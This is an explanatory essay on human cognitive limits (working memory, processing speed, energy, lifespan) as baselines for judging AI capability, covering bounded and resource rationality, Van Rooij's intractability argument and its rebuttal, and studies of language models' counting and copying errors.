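# Human cognitive limits as a baseline for judging AI capability

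## Human limits, machine search and what a baseline is

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on a test, under stated conditions. Most claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached or passed human level rest on comparing its score with such a baseline. The people tested have small working memories, think slowly, use very little energy and have only one lifetime to learn. Developers can give a machine more data and computation, and can run more copies of it. Researchers disagree about whether this difference should count in judging the machine's capability.

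An old arithmetic puzzle shows the difference on a small scale. The player has to make 24 from four numbers, say 4, 7, 8 and 8, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. A person might notice that 4 times 6 is 24, then spend a minute or two looking for a way to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8 (7 − 8 ÷ 8). A short computer program can instead try every possible expression. There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to fill the three gaps with operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, so the program checks at most 7,680 expressions in a fraction of a second and prints every one that equals 24.

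When a person and a machine solve the same puzzle, it is not always clear that they have shown the same ability. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Humans*, a talk on doing more with less, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2019) pointed out that Kasparov used about as much power as a light bulb and considered perhaps three moves a second, while Deep Blue used far more power and examined at least tens of thousands of times as many moves. Griffiths sees the match as a sign of how powerful human thought is. It could also be a sign that winning at chess does not require human thought. The disagreement is over whether to judge ability by the result alone or also by the resources used to reach it.

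### The limits people work under

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information from moment to moment. *The Magical Number Seven*, a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, is the source of the best-known figure for its size, seven. Miller drew on experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words, although a word picked from a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of familiar units, or "chunks", and hardly at all by how much each unit contains. People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 digits.

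Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) lowered the limit to three to five chunks and treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) gives the current figure as about three or four items or well-learned chunks. Silent repetition can hide the limit. In one experiment the paper cites, people who could not silently repeat the items recalled about three chunks, however long the list and however large the chunks. Chunks are an awkward unit for a baseline because what counts as a chunk depends on what a person has already learned. A chess master and a beginner can hold about the same number of chunks, but the master's chunks contain much more information about a chess position.

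The brain's power supply is also small. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the usual figure of 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* equates this to about 400 kilocalories a day. The brain uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy but makes up about 2% of its mass. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that only about 3 of the 20 watts go to computing and communication. Comparisons of brain and data-centre energy use should state which figure they use, since the choice changes the ratio nearly sevenfold.

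The most disputed number concerns speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that deliberate human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister glossed the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. To measure it, one works out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignores variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word that makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at

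2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The rate does not depend on how hard the typist strikes the keys, and the fingers don't seem to be what slows people down. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits a second with almost no movement. The senses collect about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than a person acts on.

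Ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The survey lists 39 for speech across 17 languages and about 13 for listening to English. Listeners presumably take in more than a third of what speakers convey, so some of the spread must come from how researchers count bits.

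Several objections concern more than the exact figure. One is that people feel they see a whole scene in sharp detail, and some reportedly have photographic memories. Zheng and Meister answer that vision loses its detail a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and that a person with a photographic memory should easily win memory championships, yet the winners stay near the usual rate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, while accepting it for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 whose title states that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) resolves much of this disagreement by distinguishing between choosing an action and carrying it out. Someone solving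 a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Placing the fingers, holding the grip and correcting by touch take far more information, and the 10 bits include none of it. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head.

For comparing people with machines, the estimate therefore suits tests in which a person reads a problem, thinks and writes an answer. It would badly understate what a person does while folding laundry. It also doesn't describe the brain's hardware, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 to perform 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations a second. The bottleneck is conscious thought, which handles one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, and that a player who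 could examine them side by side would have a large advantage.

Lifespan also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who lives 78 years has about 684,000 hours and sleeps through roughly a third of them. A reader who finished two books a week from age 8 to age 78 would get through 7,280 (*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, 2019). At 100,000 words a book, that is some 730 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The 10-bit rate is disputed, but the reading figure does not depend on it and is enough to show that no expert has read more than a small fraction of the text used to train such a model. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths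 (2020) identifies limits on time, computation and communication, and attributes much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to them.

### Simon and the good-enough choice

The idea that a theory of thinking should start from these limits goes back to Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Economists of the 1950s usually described a chooser who knows every option, works out what would follow from each and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon asked how choosing would work given the information and computing power that real creatures have. One of his examples is a house seller who sets an acceptable price each day, without surveying all possible buyers. The seller takes the highest offer above that price if one arrives, and otherwise sets a new price the next day.

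A second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), described an imaginary animal that needs only food and can see only a short way ahead. It wanders at random until it spots something to eat, then goes there and eats. Simon showed that the animal stands a good chance of surviving without comparing options, provided that food is not too thinly scattered. He called this kind of choice satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough and then stopping. In *Models of Man* (1957), he used the term bounded rationality for the wider idea that people choose with limited time, information and computing power, and settle for what is good enough.

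Simon never defined the term much more precisely. According to Griffiths, Simon wrote in a letter to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that he had been vague on purpose, to make people think about alternatives. But "good enough" leaves open which of many shortcuts is the right one. Later researchers have tried to settle that question with resource rationality, the study of how to make the best use of limited time and computation. Simon was clearly arguing against the ideal reasoner, an imagined agent that always finds the best answer its information allows, instantly and without effort. Griffiths stresses that neither people nor computers can be that agent, because both have limited computation.

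### Search, training and test-time compute

The program solved the number puzzle by search, generating candidate answers and checking them. Search works well when checking is quick and reliable, as it is with arithmetic, and badly when nobody can tell a good candidate from a poor one. The person also searched, but started from the thought that 24 is 4 times 6 and so tried only a handful of candidates. That thought is a heuristic, a simple rule that usually gives a good enough answer. It can fail, because some solvable sets of numbers have no obvious multiplication, and then the person gives up while the program keeps searching. Machines use heuristics too. Chess programs estimate how promising a position looks because they cannot follow every line to the end of the game.

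A modern AI system uses computation at two stages. In training, developers adjust the system's internal settings over a very large number of examples or practice attempts, before anyone gives it the problem of interest. Test-time compute is the computation the system then uses to work on that problem. A language model can use more of it by writing out longer chains of intermediate steps, or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *Less is More* (2025) points out that language models look fast because a great deal of hardware works in parallel, and that training them can take weeks. A quick answer may therefore depend on a large amount of earlier computation.

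Machine search has limits too, although writers often call it "unconstrained" as shorthand when contrasting it with the constrained human mind. All computing needs hardware, memory, communication and energy, and *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists some of the physical limits that no design can avoid, such as the speed of light. The number of candidates to check becomes a limit much sooner. With eight numbers instead of four, the puzzle above has about 283 billion candidate expressions, and a machine that checks a billion a second needs nearly five minutes. With twelve numbers, the same machine needs about 3,700 years.

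A machine's owner can increase its computing power. A thousand such machines would finish the twelve-number puzzle in under four years, and a better heuristic might finish it in an afternoon. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* points out that engineers can add servers, while the brain is confined to the skull. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, write that people and computers have different limits, since computers calculate extremely fast, escape the human bounds on working memory and do not tire. People can also add to their resources with pencils, libraries and colleagues, but they still have to process everything slowly, through a working memory that holds only a few items. More computing power does not always help. Checkers is a solved game, so a program that already plays it perfectly would not play better with another thousand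 processors.

### Three questions a baseline may answer

The conditions are part of a baseline's definition, so whoever sets a baseline has to choose them to suit the purpose of the comparison. People use baselines to judge whether a machine can replace a particular person, how hard a task is, and how intelligent a system is. A baseline that works for one of these purposes can be badly misleading for another.

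If a firm wants to know whether software could do its bookkeeping, the relevant human baseline is the bookkeeper it employs or would otherwise hire, working with the usual spreadsheet, the usual deadline and a colleague to ask about odd invoices. Testing that person alone and without tools would make the software look better than it should. The resources the software uses matter to the firm only as a cost. Ten thousand attempts at each invoice are acceptable if somebody can tell which attempt is right and the total cost, including the hours people spend checking, is less than the bookkeeper's salary.

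Measuring how hard a task is requires a sizeable group of people whose background one can describe, and the spread of their results, including what share succeeded and how long they took. One expert's score shows little more than that the task is possible. Even a careful rating based on a group measures difficulty only for people. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper, largely because the intermediate results exceed a memory of three or four chunks, but a pocket calculator does it at once. Human difficulty is therefore a good guide to machine difficulty only where the machine shares the limit that makes the task hard for people.

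Judging intelligence is the most demanding use of a baseline, because what a score shows about intelligence depends on how the test-taker achieved it. Solving the number puzzle on a first encounter is stronger evidence of intelligence than solving it after ten years' practice. The 7,680-expression program's success is almost no evidence, since the programmer did the thinking. A baseline for this purpose needs people who are new to the problem and who get the same information and number of tries as the machine. Game organisers have partly matched conditions in StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, by letting programs compete with people only after slowing them to a rate of actions that humans can sustain, Zheng and Meister report. This cap does not limit how much computation goes into choosing each action. Full matching is impossible, because nobody can give a person 7,680 tries in a second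 or run a data centre on 20 watts, so any comparison requires deciding which differences to equalise, which to report and which to ignore.

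## The argument that limited resources explain human intelligence

Some researchers think that comparing people with machines undervalues people. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports on a University of Pennsylvania symposium where the psychologist Molly Crockett asked how people came to expect so much from machines and so little from themselves and each other. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's mental work. This definition includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper", a person workers paid to wake them. Guest argues that every such device depends on human thinking, and that hiding this distorts the study of the mind.

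Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that scientists who treat current AI systems as models of the mind end up with an impoverished picture of human cognition. They also offer a proof that training a system on data cannot produce human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time. If they are right, a system that looks human-like is what they call a decoy, and a harder test would show that it is not human-like.

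### The proof and its weak point

In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of situations paired with things people might do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like people slightly more often than chance would.

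Suppose there are 100 possible responses to a situation and a person might plausibly give any of 5. A program that picks at random gives a human-like response 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat 5% by some margin. In symbols, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where A(s) is the program's response to situation s, B_s is the set of responses a person might give, B is the set of all possible responses, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time either. The bar is deliberately very low.

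To show that even this is too hard, Van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle about predicting labels. The solver sees strings of n binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. For strings of 100 digits, one permitted version of the puzzle counts about 50.1% accuracy as noticeably better. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard in general, even though they are so different. Computer scientists know of no method for NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and nearly all believe none exists.

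Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could give it the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program beat a coin toss, a good program must exist, and otherwise almost certainly none does. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's puzzle efficiently. Since the puzzle has no efficient solution, Ingenia cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will go wrong in exponentially many situations, however well it seems to perform. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because efficiently making and joining the pieces would solve the whole problem.

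The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, while Ingenia's examples follow the patterns of human behaviour. A method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

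Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof works exactly as before, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs in 2012. The same method would "prove" that no system can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Special cases of a hard problem can be easy. For example, satisfying an arbitrary list of logical conditions is NP-hard, but the task is easy when each condition involves only two variables. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore has to use some fact about human behaviour.

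One possible defence is that the examples are not wholly arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate them efficiently. That condition still allows patterns no person would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recovery. A better defence is that people can carry out any procedure step by step, so their behaviour includes the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long procedures, and that learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down. The objection succeeds against the proof as it stands, but it does not show, and Guerzhoy does not claim, that a machine can learn human-like cognition from data.

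Much then depends on inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data leads a learner to one conclusion over another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sets out the standard "no free lunch" result that, averaged over every possible pattern, all learning methods make the same number of errors. A method that does well on some tasks must therefore do badly on others. No learner, human or otherwise, is general in that sense. People learn quickly in the kind of world that suits their biases.

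Another objection is that machines should not be compared with a single person. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists rely on shared methods, peer review and a language that people have refined over thousands of years, and groups can outperform their most capable members. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also point out that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a model trained on it learns from a narrow sample of humanity.

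Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that one doctor's exam score is a poor measure of what a hospital can do. But a person who takes an exam alone has already learned from other people, through language, written numbers and years of school, and a language model has learned from the writing of millions. Their claim that AI systems process information in isolation no longer holds, since developers now run groups of AI agents that divide up work and send each other messages. If human ability should be judged by teams, AI ability may need to be judged that way too, and the objection does not establish whether human or AI teams would do better.

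### Three limits and what they produce

Griffiths asks why human intelligence has the features that critics find lacking in machines. He uses a method from cognitive science, which is to work out what problem a mind has to solve, find the ideal solution, and use that solution to explain what people do. David Marr and others had applied this method to particular abilities, such as vision, but Griffiths applies it to everything people do. He argues that all the problems people face share the same limits on time, computation and communication.

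People have limited time, so they have to learn from limited data. An ancestor who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them. A fixed lifespan also means that people should explore early in life and rely on what they know later, because they have more chances to use what they discover early. Griffiths cites this as one possible explanation of childhood.

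The only way to learn a lot from a little data is to start with a good inductive bias. Suppose two foragers each eat one red mushroom and fall ill from it. The first believed beforehand that red mushrooms were either all poisonous or all safe, with even odds, and now knows to avoid them all. The second believed that each mushroom was independently poisonous or safe, also with even odds, and so still gives the next one a 50% chance of being safe. The first forager will live longer in a forest where colour signals danger, but will wrongly reject half of the red mushrooms in one where colour is unrelated to poison.

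Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied people with their biases, and compares this with metalearning, a way of training a machine to learn quickly. One popular algorithm searches for starting settings, θ, from which a neural network can pick up many different tasks. For each task t it takes one learning step,

φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ),

where L_t is the network's error on the task, ∇L_t(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The algorithm then adjusts θ to make the total error after that step, the sum of L_t(φ_t) over all the tasks, as small as possible. The single step corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime, and the adjustment of θ corresponds to evolution. Tuning the starting point makes sense only when each learner gets little data. Developers can often collect more data instead, which Griffiths notes is usually easier than designing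 a good bias.

Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. A Rubik's cube has 18 possible moves at each turn, counting a half turn as one move, so looking 20 moves ahead would mean considering 18²⁰ sequences, about 10²⁵. If a solver could instead pass through ten subgoals, each within five moves of the last, they would consider at most 10 × 18⁵ sequences, about 19 million. The solution would take up to 50 moves, when 20 might have been enough. A system with enough computation can avoid the longer route by planning all the way to the end. Griffiths uses this to explain why Go experts found some moves by AI programs alien, since those moves served no recognisable subgoal but slightly improved the chance of winning many moves later.

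The cube shows the trade-off more exactly. Mathematicians have proved that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any arrangement. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. A table that stored one best move for each of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements, at 5 bits a move, would fill about 27 exabytes, or 27 million one-terabyte drives. Practical cube programs store much smaller tables and search for the rest. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and learn when to apply each one, working through subgoals such as completing one side. The whole method fits in a booklet, which at 50 kilobytes would be some 500 trillion times smaller than the table.

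Which solution is more intelligent depends on what one counts. The table is better if only the number of moves matters, but the booklet is clearly better if storage and preparation count too. Even a judge who cares only about results might find the booklet more impressive, because writing it required discovering regularities in the cube that the table leaves out. That preference places value on understanding, which a person with unlimited memory might see no need for.

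The third limit is on communication. One machine's data can be copied to another, but a person's experience dies with them unless they have told somebody. People also cannot lend each other spare brainpower directly. Griffiths attributes teaching, language, writing, the division of labour and scientific journals to this limit, because all of them transfer knowledge or work between people.

A population can even carry out a calculation that none of its members performs. Suppose that 100 people are split evenly between two rival explanations, and that a new observation is twice as likely under explanation A as under explanation B. If people in the next generation choose whom to learn from in proportion to how well each person's explanation fits the observation, about 67 of them will believe A. After another such observation, about 80 will. An ideal reasoner who began undecided would give A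 the same probabilities, 67% and then 80%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. Griffiths compares this process to the particle filter, an algorithm that spreads the calculation over many small processors. The comparison offers a mechanism for Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's point. It also suggests that collective intelligence is a way around a limit that machines mostly do not have.

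Scarcity may explain why human intelligence takes the form it does, but it cannot explain on its own why people have so much of it, as Griffiths partly acknowledges in the essay. Other animals also have short lives, one brain and no way to copy its contents, but they have not developed human-level intelligence.

### The reply to the critics, step by step

Griffiths's account suggests an answer to those who say that machines lack what is impressive about human thought. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

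1. People learn from few examples, work through subgoals and teach one another because they have little time, one fixed brain and no way to copy what they know.
2. A machine with more data, more computation and a memory that its owner can copy does not face the same scarcity, so it need not think in these ways.
3. The absence of these habits in a machine is therefore no proof that it is less intelligent than a person.
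4. Their presence is, by the same reasoning, no proof that it is more intelligent than a machine without them.

Griffiths defends the first two claims and accepts the third, saying that machines without human traits may still be intelligent in a different way. He does not go as far as the last claim.

The inference that machines need not share human limits holds only where machines have the resources that humans lack. Some problems offer little data to humans or machines. Cosmologists have one universe to observe, and a new user may give up on a program that takes weeks to adapt. Griffiths's best example is a space probe, which has little power and a slow radio link and must make decisions alone. A probe that learned slowly would do its job worse, so fast learning can't be dismissed there as merely a human trait.

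Claim 3 also needs an unlisted premise, that intelligence depends on which problems a system can solve, regardless of the resources it uses. Anyone who defines intelligence as skill in using limited resources will reject this premise, because by that definition a machine that needs many lifetimes of practice is less intelligent than a human who learns quickly. Claim 3 also defends a machine that lacks a human habit only if the machine gets the right answer by some other route, as the lookup table does for the cube.

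Supporting claim 4 requires showing that a system can pick up a habit without the ability that usually goes with it. Language models make this plausible because they learn from human writing, which is full of plans and subgoals, so a model may lay out a plan because people do. But "no proof" is a weaker claim than "no evidence". If a machine learned a new game from three examples, that would be good evidence that it could use scarce data well, whatever the origin of its skill.

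The argument also doesn't address all of Van Rooij and colleagues' objections. Their main concern is cognitive science, where a machine that solves a problem in its own way is a bad model of how people solve it, however intelligent it is. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* also criticises AI researchers' long-standing habit of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition. Griffiths's account supports the critics on this point, because it predicts that machines and people will differ.

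### Do the machines still make inhuman mistakes?

Language models make some mistakes that fit this prediction. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, so one would expect them to do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, including Griffiths, 2024) reports similar tests on o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This model did better than earlier ones, but it still got more right, with fewer steps, when the answer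 or the task was common.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that when models were asked how similar pairs of numbers were, their answers blended numerical distance with the number of digits one would have to change to turn one number into the other. By the digit measure, 199 is closer to 999 than to 200. The models tested included GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

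Language models still made counting mistakes in 2026, but on longer lists. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a representative frontier model counted repeated items almost perfectly up to 317, then broke down within a narrow range. That model no longer had the 29-or-30 problem. Across 294 measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the count rose by a tenth of the model's limit. Beyond the limit, wrong answers were still round numbers, whatever the true count. One frontier model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 when section signs did. In 77 models that can work with or without written reasoning, switching it on brought a median improvement of zero and used a median of 224 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

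Copying shows a similar pattern. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) covers strings of roughly 128 to 4,096 items, and every model got worse as the strings grew longer or more repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026) includes experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with its reasoning switched off. Given a string of 300 identical characters, the model sometimes copied too many, sometimes stopped too soon, and sometimes returned nothing. Across all the lengths tested, it gave 112 empty answers, none of them for random strings. People would find the random string harder, since "300 letter b's" is one chunk to remember and 300 random letters are far beyond anyone's working memory.

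So the mistakes still occur, and at least some of them are not just human mistakes on a larger scale. Their bearing on intelligence is less clear. A person counts sheep, coins and section signs with the same routine, the sort of economy that Griffiths attributes to limited computation. A machine would not need a shared routine if it counted correctly by other means. The model that reached 89 with commas and 19 with section signs did not count correctly, so the argument from limited resources does not excuse its mistakes. A model allowed to write and run code could avoid the problem with a few lines, so the mistakes would reflect a limit of the model alone, not of every system built with it.

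### Opposite conclusions from the same limits

Griffiths concludes that a kind of intelligence will remain uniquely human even if machines outperform people. A tradition going back to Aristotle distinguishes people from other animals by their ability to think, and Griffiths suggests that being animals is what distinguishes them from machines. His conclusion holds only if claim 2, that machines escape human scarcity, stays true. Engineers seldom have a reason to build a machine that runs on its own small power supply, acts in real time, handles every kind of task and learns from one lifetime of data. But they could, and such a machine might come to think much as people do. Being unique is also not much of a distinction, since few people would call a chess program special for examining millions of positions a second, a kind of intelligence that no person shares.

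Others think it flatters people to call these limits a different kind of intelligence. One person can master a few fields and work on one task at a time. A machine that knew every field and ran a million copies of itself could combine ideas that no single expert would ever bring together. This argument depends on the assumptions that the habits people developed under scarcity are worth little once resources are plentiful, and that more resources bring better answers. Both assumptions hold for the cube, but they are much less certain for problems where nobody can check an answer quickly, because a million copies may produce a million plausible proposals with no way to choose between them.

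Some go further and argue that humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation, since they built one almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were able to. If so, much greater intelligence may be possible. This argument assumes that limited brainpower held earlier humans back. But our species is about 300,000 years old, and the first cities are only about 6,000 years old. If the bottleneck was the slow build-up of knowledge over generations, as Griffiths's account of communication would suggest, then the timing reflects the pace of culture and is weak evidence of how much better a brain could be.

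A more hopeful argument is that people are universal learners. Given pencil, paper and enough time, a person can follow any procedure that a computer can, so a machine could be faster than people but could never understand something that people could not, in principle, understand too. The weak premise is that people have enough time. A person who checked one expression a second in the twelve-number version of the arithmetic puzzle would need 3.7 trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

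## How limited time and computation shape human reasoning

Nobody has time to check every possibility, so people must choose what to think about and when to stop. Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, doesn't specify how good that is. A shopper who buys the first acceptable jar of jam and one who reads twenty labels may both be satisficing, with different standards. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes a way to calculate what the standard should be. This approach turns the claim that limited time and computation explain human thinking into predictions, though experiments have not confirmed all of them.

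### The best strategy a mind can run

An ideal reasoner chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to the strategy a person uses to reach a decision, and subtract the cost of the thinking. In simplified notation, the best strategy is

h* = argmax_{h ∈ H_B} ( E[u(result of h)] − E[cost(h)] ),

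where "argmax" picks out the strategy h for which the difference is largest. H_B is the set of strategies, or heuristics, that the brain B can carry out. The first term is the expected value of the decision that the strategy produces. The second is its expected cost, which depends on how long the strategy takes, how much of the mind it occupies, and what else the person could have done with that time and attention.

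Suppose reading every label takes four minutes and finds a jam worth 60 cents more to the shopper than one picked at random. Buying the usual brand takes five seconds and gains 40 cents. If the shopper's time is worth 10 cents a minute, reading the labels has a net gain of 20 cents, after subtracting 40 cents for the time, and buying the usual brand has a net gain of about 39 cents. For a shopper with a nut allergy, the wrong jar could mean a night in hospital, so reading the labels is clearly better.

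Finding the best strategy is usually harder than making the original decision, so Lieder and Griffiths don't claim that people solve the formula. They suppose that evolution, learning and copying other people have already done most of the search, leaving everyone with a stock of simple rules. Because those processes have only partial information about the world, a second version of the formula averages over all the environments that fit the experience so far. A rule that works well on average will still make a person spend too long on some trivial purchases and rush some important ones.

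To study an ability, a researcher describes the problem people face, assumes a set of mental operations and how much time or computation each one takes, and calculates which strategy makes the best use of them. The researcher then compares that strategy with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher may revise the assumptions and try again, a step that critics distrust.

### The value of one more thought

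The idea of charging for thought predates Lieder and Griffiths by decades. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality, one that simply maximises expected payoff and one that also counts the cost of deliberating. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this to programs that have to decide whether to go on calculating. They treated each computation as an action with a price, whose benefit comes only from the chance that it will change what the program does next:

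value of a computation = E[value of the best action after it] − value of the best action now − cost of the computation.

A driver can reach the airport by a bridge, which takes 40 minutes, or by a tunnel, which is equally likely to take 30 or 60. The tunnel averages 45 minutes, so without further thought the driver takes the bridge. Suppose the driver could work out how long the tunnel will take by thinking about the day and the weather. Half the time the driver would switch to the tunnel and save 10 minutes, and half the time the driver would still take the bridge. The thinking would save 5 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes one minute. If the tunnel took either 42 or 48 minutes, the same thinking would save nothing, however uncertain the driver was, because the bridge would be faster either way.

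Judging computations one at a time can make a thinker stop too early. Someone choosing between two equally promising routes asks a friend, who recommends one of them. Asking only one more equally reliable friend gains nothing, because the second answer can at most produce a tie. But two more friends could outvote the first, so asking both may be worthwhile.

Russell later worked with Devika Subramanian on a standard for whole programs, called bounded optimality. A program meets it if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, unlike the ideal reasoner's, which no program can meet. Lieder and Griffiths's formula applies the same standard to brains.

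### Deciding from a single sample

People can think about an uncertain future with little computation by imagining a single way it could turn out. Statisticians call this drawing a sample, and there is evidence that people do it. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment that asked people how long a cake would bake in total, given that it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. As a group, people's guesses closely followed the real spread of baking times, but individual guesses were scattered, as if each person had remembered one or two cakes and answered from those.

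Reasoning from a few samples avoids weighing every possibility, which soon becomes infeasible. Six variables could cause one another in more than 3 million ways, and a person working out why a car won't start may have more than six to consider. Statisticians who rely on samples usually draw hundreds or thousands, so some psychologists concluded that anyone who uses only two is not doing statistical reasoning at all. Vul and colleagues instead asked how many samples are worth the time they take.

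Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options by drawing mental samples and going with the majority. Each sample takes one second and points to the right option 70% of the time. With three samples, the person chooses correctly 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. The table shows how many right decisions the person makes in an hour if carrying out each decision takes 5 seconds, and if it takes 50.

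| Samples per decision | Right decisions | Right per hour, 5-second action | Right per hour, 50-second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 360 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 420 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 353 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 301 | 54.8 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 262 | 55.2 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 232 | 55.0 |

When actions are quick, taking one sample before each decision is best, although the person is then wrong three times in ten. When actions are slow, seven samples are best, because a few seconds of thought add little to the time each decision takes. If acting took only one second, guessing without thinking would be best, because a guess every second earns more than a better choice every two seconds.

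Extra thinking helps less in the model of Vul and colleagues than in this example, because the samples come from the person's own beliefs and cannot make the person more accurate than those beliefs. Someone who is rightly 70% sure of an option will be right 70% of the time with unlimited samples and 58% of the time with one (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Three samples are then enough if each action takes 50 seconds. Vul and colleagues averaged over all degrees of certainty and assumed that a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. They found that a single sample was best whenever acting took less than about ten times as long as sampling. Letting the person stop as soon as the evidence was clear hardly changed the number of samples.

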